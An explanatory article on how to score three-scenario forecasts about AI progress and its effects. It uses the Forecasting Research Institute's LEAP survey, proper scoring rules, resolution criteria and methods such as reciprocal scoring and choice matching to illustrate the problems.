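# How to score three-scenario forecasts about advanced AI after the fact

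## What a three-scenario forecast claims and what a score is for

A three-scenario forecast presents three alternative futures. These may be three different worlds, such as slow, moderate and rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI), or low, central and high figures for a single quantity, such as the money lost to cybercrime in 2031. Forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, how much harm they will cause and when governments will step in often take this form. To score such a forecast, we wait until the date has passed, establish what happened, and calculate a number from the forecast and the outcome. How we should calculate it depends on what the forecast claimed, and two forecasts that look alike can claim very different things.

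The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores expert forecasts, runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports how its experts divided 100% probability among three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow world, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a working day. In the moderate world, it can handle almost all such jobs that take up to five days, and in the rapid world, no human freelancer outperforms it. The average expert gave 28% to slow and 23% to rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. In December 2030, the panel will vote to settle which description fits best.

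The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) covers the same year and also sorts the future by the pace of progress, with AI capabilities slowing, continuing or taking off. But it has five scenarios rather than three, because the slowed and continued paths each split in two. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", for instance, share the same slowdown but differ in how much disruption AI still causes. The report gives no probabilities. The Office puts estimates of likelihood "outside the scope of this report", says the scenarios are not predictions, and expects the real future to mix elements of several or move from one to another.

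So the UK document contains nothing to score. If progress slows and cheap open models cause wide disruption, readers in 2030 may say that Open Frontier came closest, but the Office never said how likely it was. That is not a defect in scenarios meant for stress-testing policy. Someone else could still turn them into a forecast by assigning probabilities to the three trajectories, which are more clearly distinct than the five narratives. The score would then apply to that person's forecast, not to the Office's work.

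### Three different claims

Forecasts that can be scored make one of three kinds of claim. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected all three in one survey of economists, AI professionals, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts).

One claim in a three-scenario forecast is a set of probabilities, one for each scenario. The economists in the survey gave 38.6% to slow progress by 2030, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. Once a judge has picked the scenario that happened, the outcome is only a label (slow, moderate or rapid), and a score compares the three probabilities with that label.

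Another kind gives a low, a central and a high number for one quantity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert puts a 25% chance on the US, the UK or the EU restricting the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. These dates leave four possibilities, each with a 25% chance: a restriction by 2028, between 2028 and 2030, between 2030 and 2034, or after 2034 or never. So the dates are not an early, a middle and a late scenario, and 2030 is not a prediction of the year it will happen. The outcome is a date, and a sensible score should depend on how far it is from the three stated ones.

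The remaining claim is about what follows if a scenario comes true. In the same round of the survey, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, nearly $21 billion in 2025, to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* similarly reports forecasts of 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 after slow progress and 500,000 after rapid progress. These forecasts don't indicate how likely rapid progress is, so someone who gives it a 1% chance can sincerely forecast $70 billion in losses if it happens.

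Suppose progress turns out slow and losses in 2031 come to $47 billion. An expert who gave the median figures was off by $1 billion. The expert's rapid figure was $23 billion away from the actual losses, but that gap should not count as an error, because the figure applied only if progress was rapid, and the outcome gives no direct evidence on it. Whether the expert was right to think slow progress likely is a separate question, to be judged only from the scenario probabilities. Each claim needs its own score because a different kind of outcome tests it.

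In practice, forecasters nest a low, middle and high number inside a scenario. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, which used three scenarios, economists expected US growth of 3.3% a year over 2025–2029 if AI progress is rapid, with a low figure of 1.2% and a high one of 5.5%. Readers can mistake such conditional forecasts for unconditional ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that before 2100 most panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists (roughly, AI that beats strong human professionals at nearly all non-physical work). The expert dates of 2039, 2050 and 2065 apply only if that happens. The unconditional chance is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065. These products are rough, since the figures are medians of separate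 answers, but the date with an even chance lies somewhere between 2050 and 2065. Scoring 2050 as the panel's unconditional central estimate would misstate its forecast.

A forecaster's answers to the three kinds of question also constrain each other. If their median growth forecasts are 2%, 2.5% and 3.5% under slow, moderate and rapid progress, their overall median has to lie between 2% and 3.5%, whatever probabilities they give the scenarios. Karger and colleagues checked whether participants' conditional and overall forecasts were consistent, and went back to those whose forecasts weren't.

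### Low, central and high: quantiles and coverage

Three numbers for one quantity mean little until the forecaster attaches probabilities to them, usually by stating them as quantiles. A quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated probability of falling below. The outcome has a 25% chance of falling below the 25% quantile, for example, and a 50% chance of falling below the 50% quantile, or median. Murphy and colleagues asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert gave 18% as the central figure and 9% as the 25% quantile, which means a 75% chance that the share will be at least 9%.

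"Low" and "high" mean different things in different surveys. LEAP typically asks for the 25% and 75% quantiles, so the range between them should contain the outcome half the time. The growth figures of 1.2% and 5.5% are 10% and 90% quantiles, so the range between them should contain the outcome 80% of the time. A forecaster with the same beliefs in both surveys could therefore look far more uncertain when giving the 10% and 90% quantiles.

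Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) defines such a range as one that the forecaster believes has a fixed probability of containing the true value. Coverage is used to check whether the ranges contain the outcomes about that often. If someone gives 50% ranges on twenty questions, about ten should contain the outcome. A single question provides little evidence, because the range either contains the outcome or misses it.

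Coverage is also easy to fake. A forecaster can look perfect at the 50% level by answering ten questions about cybercrime losses with "between zero and a thousand trillion dollars" and another ten with "between one dollar and two dollars". Exactly half of the ranges will contain the outcome, but none of them is informative about cybercrime. Coverage is therefore useful as a diagnostic but not as a score. The pinball loss for single quantiles and the interval score for whole ranges prevent this by penalizing distance from the outcome, and the interval score also penalizes width.

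### Why some scores reward exaggeration

A scoring rule is a formula that takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number. When that number is treated as a loss, lower is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that some of the literature uses the opposite convention, in which higher scores are better, so comparing published figures requires checking which convention each one uses.

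Absolute error can reward forecasters for claiming certainty they do not have, although it looks like a natural score. It is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that a government will block an AI release next year. Before the outcome is known, the forecaster can only work out the expected score, which is the loss in each case weighted by how likely they think that case is. Reporting 70% gives a loss of 0.3 if the event occurs and 0.7 if it does not, for an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Reporting 100% gives a loss of 0 if the event occurs and 1 if it does not, which lowers the expected loss to 0.30.

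Squaring the error removes the incentive to exaggerate. For a forecaster who believes the probability is 70%, reporting 70% now has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while reporting 100% still has an expected loss of 0.30. Reporting 60% or 80% gives 0.22. In general, the expected loss is 0.21 plus the square of the difference between the report and 70%, so reporting any other probability increases it.

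Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, make the same comparison for a smaller misstatement. A forecaster who believes 60% and announces 65% raises the expected squared loss from 0.24 to 0.2425, but lowers the expected absolute loss from 0.48 to 0.47. A larger exaggeration lowers the expected absolute loss further. Absolute error is also used in practice, and *Properization* (2018) identifies it with a standard machine-learning measure, the mean absolute error of predicted probabilities.

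The same fault does more damage with three scenarios. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a weather forecaster who believes the chances are 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain, and who is paid the probability they gave to whatever happens. Reporting those beliefs earns 0.54 on average, while reporting 100% sun earns 0.70. If the economists' AI probabilities were one person's beliefs, that person would expect to earn about 0.39 by reporting 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%, and 0.474 by putting everything on moderate progress. To earn the most, they would report 0% for rapid progress instead of 14%, although a policymaker might well want to know about the 14%.

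A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is best when forecasters report what they believe. In the notation of Waghmare and Ziegel, where $S(P,Q)$ is the expected loss from reporting $P$ when the forecaster believes $Q$, the condition is

$$S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q) \quad \text{for every } P \text{ and } Q.$$

The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $P = Q$, meaning that no other forecast does as well as the truth. Strictness matters because a rule that gives everybody a zero is also proper. Another example is the zero-one rule, which *Properization* defends as proper. It gives a loss of 0 if the outcome the forecaster thought more likely happens, and a loss of 1 otherwise. Forecasters gain nothing by lying under this rule, but they also gain nothing by being precise, because forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score.

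### Honest reports and good forecasters

Scores can reward honest reports while forecasts are coming in, and they can identify good forecasters once the outcomes are known. In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues tie part of the panelists' pay to accuracy, measured with proper scoring rules, and plan to use the same scores to find the most accurate panelists and see how their views differ. The economists in the growth survey were paid by the hour, with prizes for the best written rationales. A score computed in 2031 could still rank them, but it would not have rewarded honest reports when they made their forecasts.

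Properness guarantees the first purpose but not the second, because it is a statement about averages. If the event in the earlier example does have a 70% chance, an honest forecaster who reports 70% has a lower expected squared error than a rival who reports 100%. But if the event occurs, as it probably will, the rival scores 0 and the honest forecaster 0.09, so the rival wins on a single question 70% of the time. The honest forecaster has about an 85% chance of coming out ahead over ten independent questions of this sort and about a 99% chance over fifty, but the question of which AI scenario best describes 2030 will be settled only once.

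Forecasts of many quantities at once have the same problem. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) found that under realistic conditions, common proper scores failed to distinguish the true distribution from seriously flawed forecasts because the samples were too small.

More data does not always show which forecaster is better, because real forecasters are all wrong to some degree and proper scores rank their errors differently. If the true chance is 70%, someone who always reports 60% and someone who always reports 80% have the same expected squared error. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, favours the 60% forecaster, with an expected loss of 0.632 against 0.639. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) found that for yes-or-no events, when two forecasts miss by the same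 amount in opposite directions, the logarithmic score always favours the less confident one, and another proper rule, the spherical score, favours the more confident one. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such differences persist even with unlimited data. All of these rules rank a perfect forecaster first, but nobody is likely to forecast AI perfectly, so the choice of rule can affect who ranks highest.

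Greenberg, who designed scores for an app that trains people to judge probabilities, treats rewarding honesty as one desirable property of a score among several, and is willing to give up properness where it conflicts with the others. Another of these properties, that a few extreme scores should not dominate the rest, matters for finding good forecasters. If a rule puts no upper limit on the loss, one or two terrible answers can affect a forecaster's average more than a hundred ordinary ones, and it may take many more questions before the ranking is a good guide to skill.

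The two purposes can also interfere with each other. When a ranking offers a large prize for first place, forecasters try to maximize their chance of beating everyone else instead of minimizing their expected loss. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that this can encourage more extreme forecasts even when the underlying scoring rule is proper. In the single-question contest above, a forecaster who believes 70% and faces an honest rival should report 100%.

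## Deciding which scenario happened

Before a three-scenario forecast can be scored, someone has to decide which scenario happened. A forecast of a year's cybercrime losses can be checked by looking up a number, but deciding whether AI progress was slow, moderate or rapid takes judgement, and people who agree on every fact can still disagree about the label.

The LEAP survey is a useful case because its designers wrote their rules in advance and still ran into trouble. In the first wave, in summer 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked what percentage of the panel will, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress "as best matching the general level of AI progress". If the panel has changed much by then, the organisers will ask a similar group of experts to choose instead. The conditional forecasts of cybercrime losses that the Forecasting Research Institute collected also depend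 on this kind of judgement.

### Three stories about 2030

Murphy and colleagues wrote each scenario as a few paragraphs about what AI can do by the end of 2030. These strands run through all three:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews; breakthroughs remain almost entirely human | Automated labs with human assistants make rapid improvements, but no revolutions | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
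| Freelance software jobs | About half of eight-hour jobs | Almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer does better |
| Writing | Respectable short stories; novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that publishers would accept with normal editing | Novels of prize-winning quality |
| Driving | No car can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis go anywhere a human driver can | Robotaxis are also 99.9% safer than human drivers |
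| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing too |

The scenarios describe what AI systems can do, not how widely people use them. A capability counts if some system has it, the computing costs no more than a professional was paid in 2025 for the same amount of time, and the system is typically at least as reliable as a professional.

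AI capabilities may advance at different speeds. By December 2030, AI systems could outperform every freelance programmer and finish years of research in weeks, while no car can drive itself everywhere and household robots still need help with the dishwasher. Two rows of the table would then match the rapid column and two the slow one. Murphy and colleagues anticipated this and told respondents to pick the scenario that fits best overall. That keeps the question short, but it leaves each voter to decide how to weigh progress in programming against progress in robotics.

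Evidence from 2025 and 2026 already puts the strands at different points. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest software task, in human working time, that a system completes 80% of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the record was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. It rose to 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, when METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Driving was much further behind when LEAP began. Murphy and colleagues estimated that self-driving cars provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, all in Waymo cars, which drive without human help but only in limited conditions.

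Even METR's software figure does not settle the software row. METR's tasks are not freelance jobs, and its measure does not account for the scenario's limit on cost. The slow scenario requires success on about half of eight-hour jobs, whereas METR reports the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time. A system that succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks will presumably succeed on a smaller share of eight-hour tasks, and the clause comes true only if that share is at least about half. The answer may also change from month to month.

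### Is the slowest scenario slow enough?

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario assumes enough progress to bring AI close to artificial general intelligence. Respondents had no "none of these" option, so someone who expected AI to stall in 2025 had to choose among three scenarios in which it keeps advancing. Bouchard pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032, while the slow scenario has simple ones by the end of 2030. Starting the scale at such rapid progress might also push answers upwards, because respondents tend to treat the middle of a scale as the normal case.

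The wording of a question can have a large effect on people's forecasts. Bouchard noted that in a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with a few familiar rare events for comparison, the median was 1 in 15 million. In another 2023 survey, AI researchers gave even odds of very powerful AI by 2047 when asked about automating "tasks", and by 2116 when asked about automating "occupations".

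Connacher Murphy, LEAP's lead author, replied to Bouchard on the same forum in a personal capacity. He said the phrase "best matching" means that a world with less progress than the slow scenario still counts as slow, and one beyond the rapid scenario still counts as rapid. He argued that adding scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other LEAP questions cover the extremes. He also reported that some panelists had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. He thought the extinction figures showed the difficulty of measuring tiny probabilities more than the effect of phrasing.

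Murphy is right that "best matching" lets a respondent choose a scenario whatever happens, but it also makes the answer less informative. A 2030 vote for the slow scenario could mean that AI did roughly what the scenario describes or that it did almost nothing new, and those outcomes would have very different consequences for anyone who had relied on the forecast.

It is harder to tell whether the high floor changed the answers. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the Institute, argued that respondents gave the slow scenario only 28%, so most of them cannot have found it too ambitious as a floor. Bouchard replied that one could have explained away a high figure just as easily. Bouchard's argument is stronger. To find out how much the wording mattered, researchers would have to ask a comparable group a version of the question with a lower floor.

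### Three questions that sound alike

The criticism that changed the report was about something else. Murphy and colleagues had asked for a share of panelists, but they first published the answers (28% for slow and 23% for rapid) as the average expert's probabilities for the scenarios, and the figures are easy to misread that way. Bouchard raised the mismatch, and credits titotal, a blogger, with a full account of the error and with convincing the Institute that it was one. The confusion is between three questions:

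- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is the panel to choose "rapid"?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. They expect the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress really is rapid, and 20% of the time if it is not. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

$$0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2 = 0.361.$$

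The chance of a correct verdict contributes 20.7 points of that 36.1%, and the chance of a mistaken one contributes the other 15.4. A reader who took 36.1% as the forecaster's probability of rapid progress would overestimate it by more than half.

The same two figures can also be read as shares of the panel, with 90% of panelists choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it is not. The forecaster must give a single number for the share, and the best number depends on the score. Under squared error, the best answer is the probability-weighted average of the two shares, which is again 36.1%. Its expected loss is 0.087, compared with 0.113 for an answer of 20%. Under absolute error, the best answer is the median, which is 20% because the forecaster considers that share more likely. Its expected loss is 0.161, compared with 0.248 for 36.1%.

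Murphy and colleagues use squared error to score forecasts of single numbers, such as the share of panelists who will agree with a statement, so this forecaster should answer 36.1%. Reporting the sincere belief of 23% would raise the expected loss to 0.104. The scoring rule therefore rewards forecasters for stating something other than their own view of AI progress, and nobody can infer that view from the answer. Someone who thinks rapid progress is impossible, but expects 36.1% of panelists to call any impressive AI rapid, would give the same answer.

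Bouchard gives the example of asking forecasters what percentage of volcanologists will say, in 2050, that Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland has erupted. The true share will be close to 0% or 100%, so in Bouchard's view a forecaster who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance should answer 100%. That is correct under absolute error, but under squared error the best answer is 51%, the forecaster's own probability. Squared error therefore rewards forecasters for reporting the probability of the event when the judges are sure to agree and be right, but judges of AI progress in 2030 are unlikely to agree so closely.

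Few respondents are likely to have worked all this out during a long survey. In the discussion under Bouchard's post, one LEAP forecaster said they had read the question as asking for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. By early December 2025 the Institute had changed its report, which now describes 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. Respondents probably read the question in different ways, so the new description can't make their answers comparable.

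Asking forecasters to predict the panel's vote is still useful. The Institute cannot reward accurate beliefs about rapid progress unless something counts as the outcome, and a vote provides that. A forecaster who would call any world rapid can also still earn a good score by predicting what less stubborn colleagues will say. The problem is that a single probability combines the forecaster's belief about progress with their prediction of the vote. A survey could ask separately for the probability of rapid progress, the share of panelists who will choose "rapid" if it happens, and the share who will choose "rapid" if it doesn't. In the example, the answers would be 23%, 90% and 20%, and the Institute could score the last two after the vote.

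The Institute's question about whether most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists is clearer, because respondents give one probability for one event that either happens or doesn't. Their answers still mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel.

### When no hard fact will settle it

Murphy and colleagues prefer to settle questions with published data. For self-driving cars, for instance, they will use company reports, or consult at least three outside experts if the reports are missing. When no data exist, they plan to ask panelists to estimate the true value on the resolution date.

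Such an estimate can be uncertain even when published research exists. Murphy and colleagues relied on a working paper when they told respondents that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours. The next version of that paper gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If a growth forecast starts from 2% and the outcome comes from a series that starts at 4.1%, half of the apparent growth in AI use may be due to the change of method.

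The resolution criteria also don't specify how to weight the expert groups in the 2030 vote. Murphy and colleagues told forecasters that the panel was 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% industry staff and 35% policy experts. Among the 339 experts who answered at least one of the first three waves, the split was about 22%, 20%, 22% and 35%, and the published results weight the four groups equally. The choice of weights probably matters little, because the groups' forecasts were similar. For example, if 40% of computer scientists, 20% of economists, 50% of industry staff and 30% of policy experts voted "rapid", the total would be 36% with the announced mix and 35% with equal weights. But the Institute could easily have set the weights in 2025, and setting them after the vote would look suspicious.

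Voters who are also forecasters are a bigger worry. Many of the people who vote in December 2030 will have forecast that vote in 2025, and because accuracy earns prizes, they have a reason to vote for the scenario they forecast. Suppose 200 people vote and the scenario with the most votes wins. Moderate gets 81 votes, rapid 79 and slow 40. If two moderate voters who had forecast rapid progress switch their votes to rapid, rapid wins 81 to 79. If forecasts are scored against the vote shares instead, the same two switches only move the rapid share from 39.5% to 40.5%.

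Using vote shares protects the result against a few interested voters, but not against many voters who lean the same way. If 20 of the 200 shift from rapid to moderate, the rapid share falls by ten points. These voters need not be dishonest. In a mixed world, someone who has spent five years telling colleagues that progress would be slow will tend to notice the areas where it was slow, such as robotics. The safest remedy is to have people who made no forecasts decide which scenario happened. If that is impossible, the organisers can publish how each group of past forecasters voted, so that readers can see whether the optimists and sceptics of 2025 judged 2030 differently.

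#### Predicting other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward careful forecasts on questions that may never have an answer. Organisers split forecasters with good track records into separate groups and score each person by how close their forecast is to the other group's median. The hope is that a forecaster who expects the other group to research the question and come close to the truth will try to do the same. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) recommends the method for long-range scenarios in particular.

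The main test used questions that could be resolved. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people online, kept 1,284 after checks, and had them forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for prizes for accuracy against the real outcomes, another competed for prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a random draw. The two competing groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. The median standardised error of people's central forecasts, where lower is better, was −0.53 for the group that competed on real outcomes, −0.52 for the group that predicted superforecasters and −0.34 for the control group.

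A second measure used all five quantiles each person gave, from 5% to 95%. Here the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the group scored on outcomes (−0.51 against −0.61). That difference deserves little weight, because the measure adds up the squared distance of every quantile from the outcome, which favours people who understate their uncertainty. Karger and colleagues give the example of temperature quantiles of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees and an outcome of 75, for a total of 1,125. Someone who wrote 80 five times would have scored 125. The measure therefore cannot show which group described its uncertainty better.

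The experiment also tested the method under easier conditions than an AI survey would. Participants had to predict the answers of proven forecasters, and the questions were about the next few weeks.

A second study used questions that nobody could settle. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, with and without thirteen policies or bundles of policies. The teams had no contact with each other for two weeks, and each member's prize depended on how close their estimates were to the other team's medians. The teams ranked the policies very similarly by deaths prevented in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings).

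Agreement between two teams is weaker evidence than it looks, because teams that read the same newspapers can make the same mistake. The forecasters' median for deaths in 2020, assuming no change in policy, was 280,000, and the real figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes given answers that differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average.

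Karger and colleagues acknowledge this incentive. A forecaster who believes rapid AI progress has a 23% chance but expects the other team's median to be 15% does best by reporting 15%. They reply that strong forecasters have little reason to expect bias from one another. That is plausible for oil prices but less so for AI, where people often think they know the direction of the other side's bias.

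A forecaster may also hold back a private insight, expecting that the other team won't have it. Karger and colleagues answer that a large team would probably find it too. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Forecasters may also settle into a lazy consensus, where each writes down the obvious number because they expect everyone else to. Karger and colleagues think that a single forecaster known to work hard would break this consensus, since the others would then need to work hard to match them. To prevent collusion between friends on different teams, they suggest keeping team membership secret.

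#### Rewarding honest votes

Reciprocal scoring produces a forecast, not a verdict on which scenario happened. For a vote like LEAP's, the organisers need honest answers to a multiple-choice question, and the Institute says it may use choice matching. In this method, from *Honesty via Choice-Matching* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019), each person answers the question and predicts how everyone else will answer. A person's score combines their own prediction score with the average prediction score of the other people who gave the same answer.

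Suppose a voter thinks 2030 looks rapid and expects the other votes to split 20% slow, 40% moderate and 40% rapid. The voter assumes that others who see a rapid world expect about the same split, while those who see a moderate world expect 20%, 55% and 25%. If the voter dishonestly votes "moderate", part of their score will depend on the predictions of others who voted "moderate". The voter expects the squared error of those predictions to be higher by 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045. If the two parts of the score count equally, the dishonest vote adds 0.0225 to the voter's expected loss.

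The incentive to vote honestly works only if people who believe the same scenario happened expect similar votes from the panel, and people who believe different scenarios happened expect different ones. Cvitanić and colleagues point to psychological research in which people's own answers strongly influence their guesses about everyone else's. They also show that honesty is not the only stable outcome. If everyone swapped "slow" and "rapid" when voting, no one person would gain by switching back, though it is hard to see why a panel would do this.

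Choice matching rewards a sincere opinion, which can still be mistaken. It works only if the reward is larger than whatever a voter could gain from making an old forecast look good. If any answer gets no votes from the other panelists, a voter receives a fixed score whatever they do, so the incentive to vote honestly disappears. An option for "less progress than any of these" would be useful to readers, but if no panelist chose it in 2030, no one would be rewarded for honesty.

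### Settling the rules in advance

Most of these difficulties come from decisions that somebody has to make after the date, when everyone knows which forecasters each decision favours. Question writers can make almost all of these decisions beforehand.

The first step is to break each scenario into clauses that a stranger could check. For the software row, a writer could set aside 200 real freelance jobs from 2025 and count how many an AI system completes to the client's satisfaction within the cost limit. "Almost all" needs a number, such as 90%. The original categories also leave gaps. If AI systems could do 90% of the eight-hour jobs but only half of the five-day ones, they would exceed the slow scenario but fall short of the moderate one. The writer might decide that slow continues until AI completes 90% of the five-day jobs. "Below slow" would mean completing less than half of the eight-hour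 jobs, and "above rapid" could cover projects that no human freelancer could finish.

Each term should also have only one definition. The main text of the Institute's announcement of its results on artificial general intelligence defined the term as AI that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every occupation made up mostly of such tasks. A footnote defined it as AI that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. A system could meet the first definition years before the second.

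Once each clause has a verdict, someone must combine the verdicts into an overall label. Suppose the five rows of the table come out as rapid for research and software, moderate for writing, and slow for driving and household robots. Choosing the scenario with the most rows gives a tie between slow and rapid. Choosing the middle verdict gives moderate, which fits only one of the five rows. Either rule can work if forecasters know it when they answer. It is usually better to ask for probabilities for each row as well, because those forecasts can still be scored when nobody is satisfied with the overall label.

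The remaining decisions are who judges, when, and from which evidence. The judge should have made no forecast, and there should be a named replacement. If several judges vote, the rules must specify what happens in a tie. Besides the judging date, the rules need to set the last day on which evidence counts, since test results and statistics for December often appear in spring. They must also specify which release to use if a statistical agency revises its figures.

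#### An incident count

A forecast of how many AI incidents will happen in 2027 could be based on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI systems. The database relies largely on news reports. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review it. Reports of the same event share one incident number. People can add an event long after it happened.

Suppose the three scenarios for 2027 are fewer than 300 incidents, 300 to 450, and more than 450. On 31 January 2028 the database lists 290 incidents for 2027, which matches the low scenario. By December, contributors have added 50 more incidents from 2027, and the new total of 340 matches the middle scenario. If the editors have also started searching the news with better software, the total might reach 480, which matches the high scenario. The same amount of harm could therefore produce any of the three outcomes.

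A rule that sets the date of the count and requires an archived copy of the database solves the problem of late additions. The rule should also assign each incident to the year it happened, not the year it was reported. Better searching can also raise the count, so its effect needs a separate check. Suppose the database lists 300 incidents for 2026 and 480 for 2027, but the 2026 search method finds only 320 of the 480 when applied to 2027 news. The raw count rose by 60%, but the count using the same search method rose by about 7%.

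The question writer must choose one of these counts. If the forecast is about harm, the count at constant effort is better. A narrower count, such as incidents in which someone died, may be better still, because deaths are less likely to go unreported when few people are looking for incidents. Anyone can submit reports, so a forecaster who predicted more than 450 could raise the count by filing overlooked cases. The rules should exclude submissions by participants, or at least flag them.

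#### A delayed law

"Will there be a law?" can have different correct answers on the same day, depending on whether it means a law that has been signed or one whose duties have begun. Colorado's governor signed an AI act in May 2024 that places duties on companies that use AI in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. The duties were due to begin on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 the state passed another act that moved the start to 30 June 2026.

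Suppose that in June 2024 someone gave a 10% chance that Colorado would have repealed its AI law by 31 March 2026, a 20% chance that it would still be law but not yet binding, and a 70% chance that companies would have to comply. The second happened, so the forecaster had given 20% to the actual outcome. If the question had been only whether Colorado would have an AI law, the same beliefs would have put 90% on the right answer. If the only options had been "no law" and "companies must comply", neither would have described the delayed law.

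The phrase "in force" is also too vague. The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its first bans did not apply until 2 February 2025, and most of its other duties were to follow later. A question about whether the Act was in force by the end of 2024 would resolve as yes, even though no company had to obey its bans yet. The writer should name the relevant article and the date it first applies. The rules should also specify what happens if a court suspends the article or an amendment replaces it before that date.

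The same care applies to questions like the one the Institute asked its panel in 2026, about a major government restricting the release of an AI model. A formal order clearly counts. A company holding a model back after officials privately ask it to is a harder case, and forecasters need to know whether it counts before they answer.

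## Scoring probabilities given to three scenarios

Once a judge has decided whether progress was slow, moderate or rapid, forecasters can score the probabilities with any of several formulas. The Brier, logarithmic and ranked probability scores are all strictly proper, but they can rank the same two forecasters differently.

Call the probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. Let $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ be 1 for the scenario that happened and 0 for the other two (or the vote shares, if a panel splits). The Brier score adds up the squared gaps:

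$$\text{Brier} = (p_1-o_1)^2+(p_2-o_2)^2+(p_3-o_3)^2.$$

The logarithmic score is $-\ln p_k$, where $k$ is the scenario that happened. The ranked probability score compares cumulative probabilities, starting with the chance of slow progress and then taking the chance of slow or moderate progress:

$$\text{RPS} = (p_1-o_1)^2+(p_1+p_2-o_1-o_2)^2.$$

The three probabilities add up to 1, so the second term of the ranked probability score equals $(p_3-o_3)^2$. With exactly three scenarios, the score is therefore the Brier score without its middle term. It adds the squared errors on two yes-or-no questions, whether progress was slow and whether it was rapid.

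Suppose forecaster A assigns probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30% to slow, moderate and rapid progress, forecaster B assigns 60%, 10% and 30%, and progress turns out to be rapid.

| | Logarithmic | Brier | Ranked probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10%, 60%, 30%) | 1.20 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| B (60%, 10%, 30%) | 1.20 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Equal probabilities | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Both forecasters gave 30% to what happened, so their logarithmic scores match. Their Brier scores also match, because both add the squares 0.01, 0.36 and 0.49. The ranked probability score leaves out the square for the middle scenario, which is 0.36 for A and 0.01 for B. A therefore scores 0.01 + 0.49 = 0.50 and B scores 0.36 + 0.49 = 0.85, where lower is better.

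By the logarithmic and Brier scores, A did worse than an uninformed baseline that gives each scenario a probability of one third. By the ranked probability score, A did slightly better than that baseline and B did much worse.

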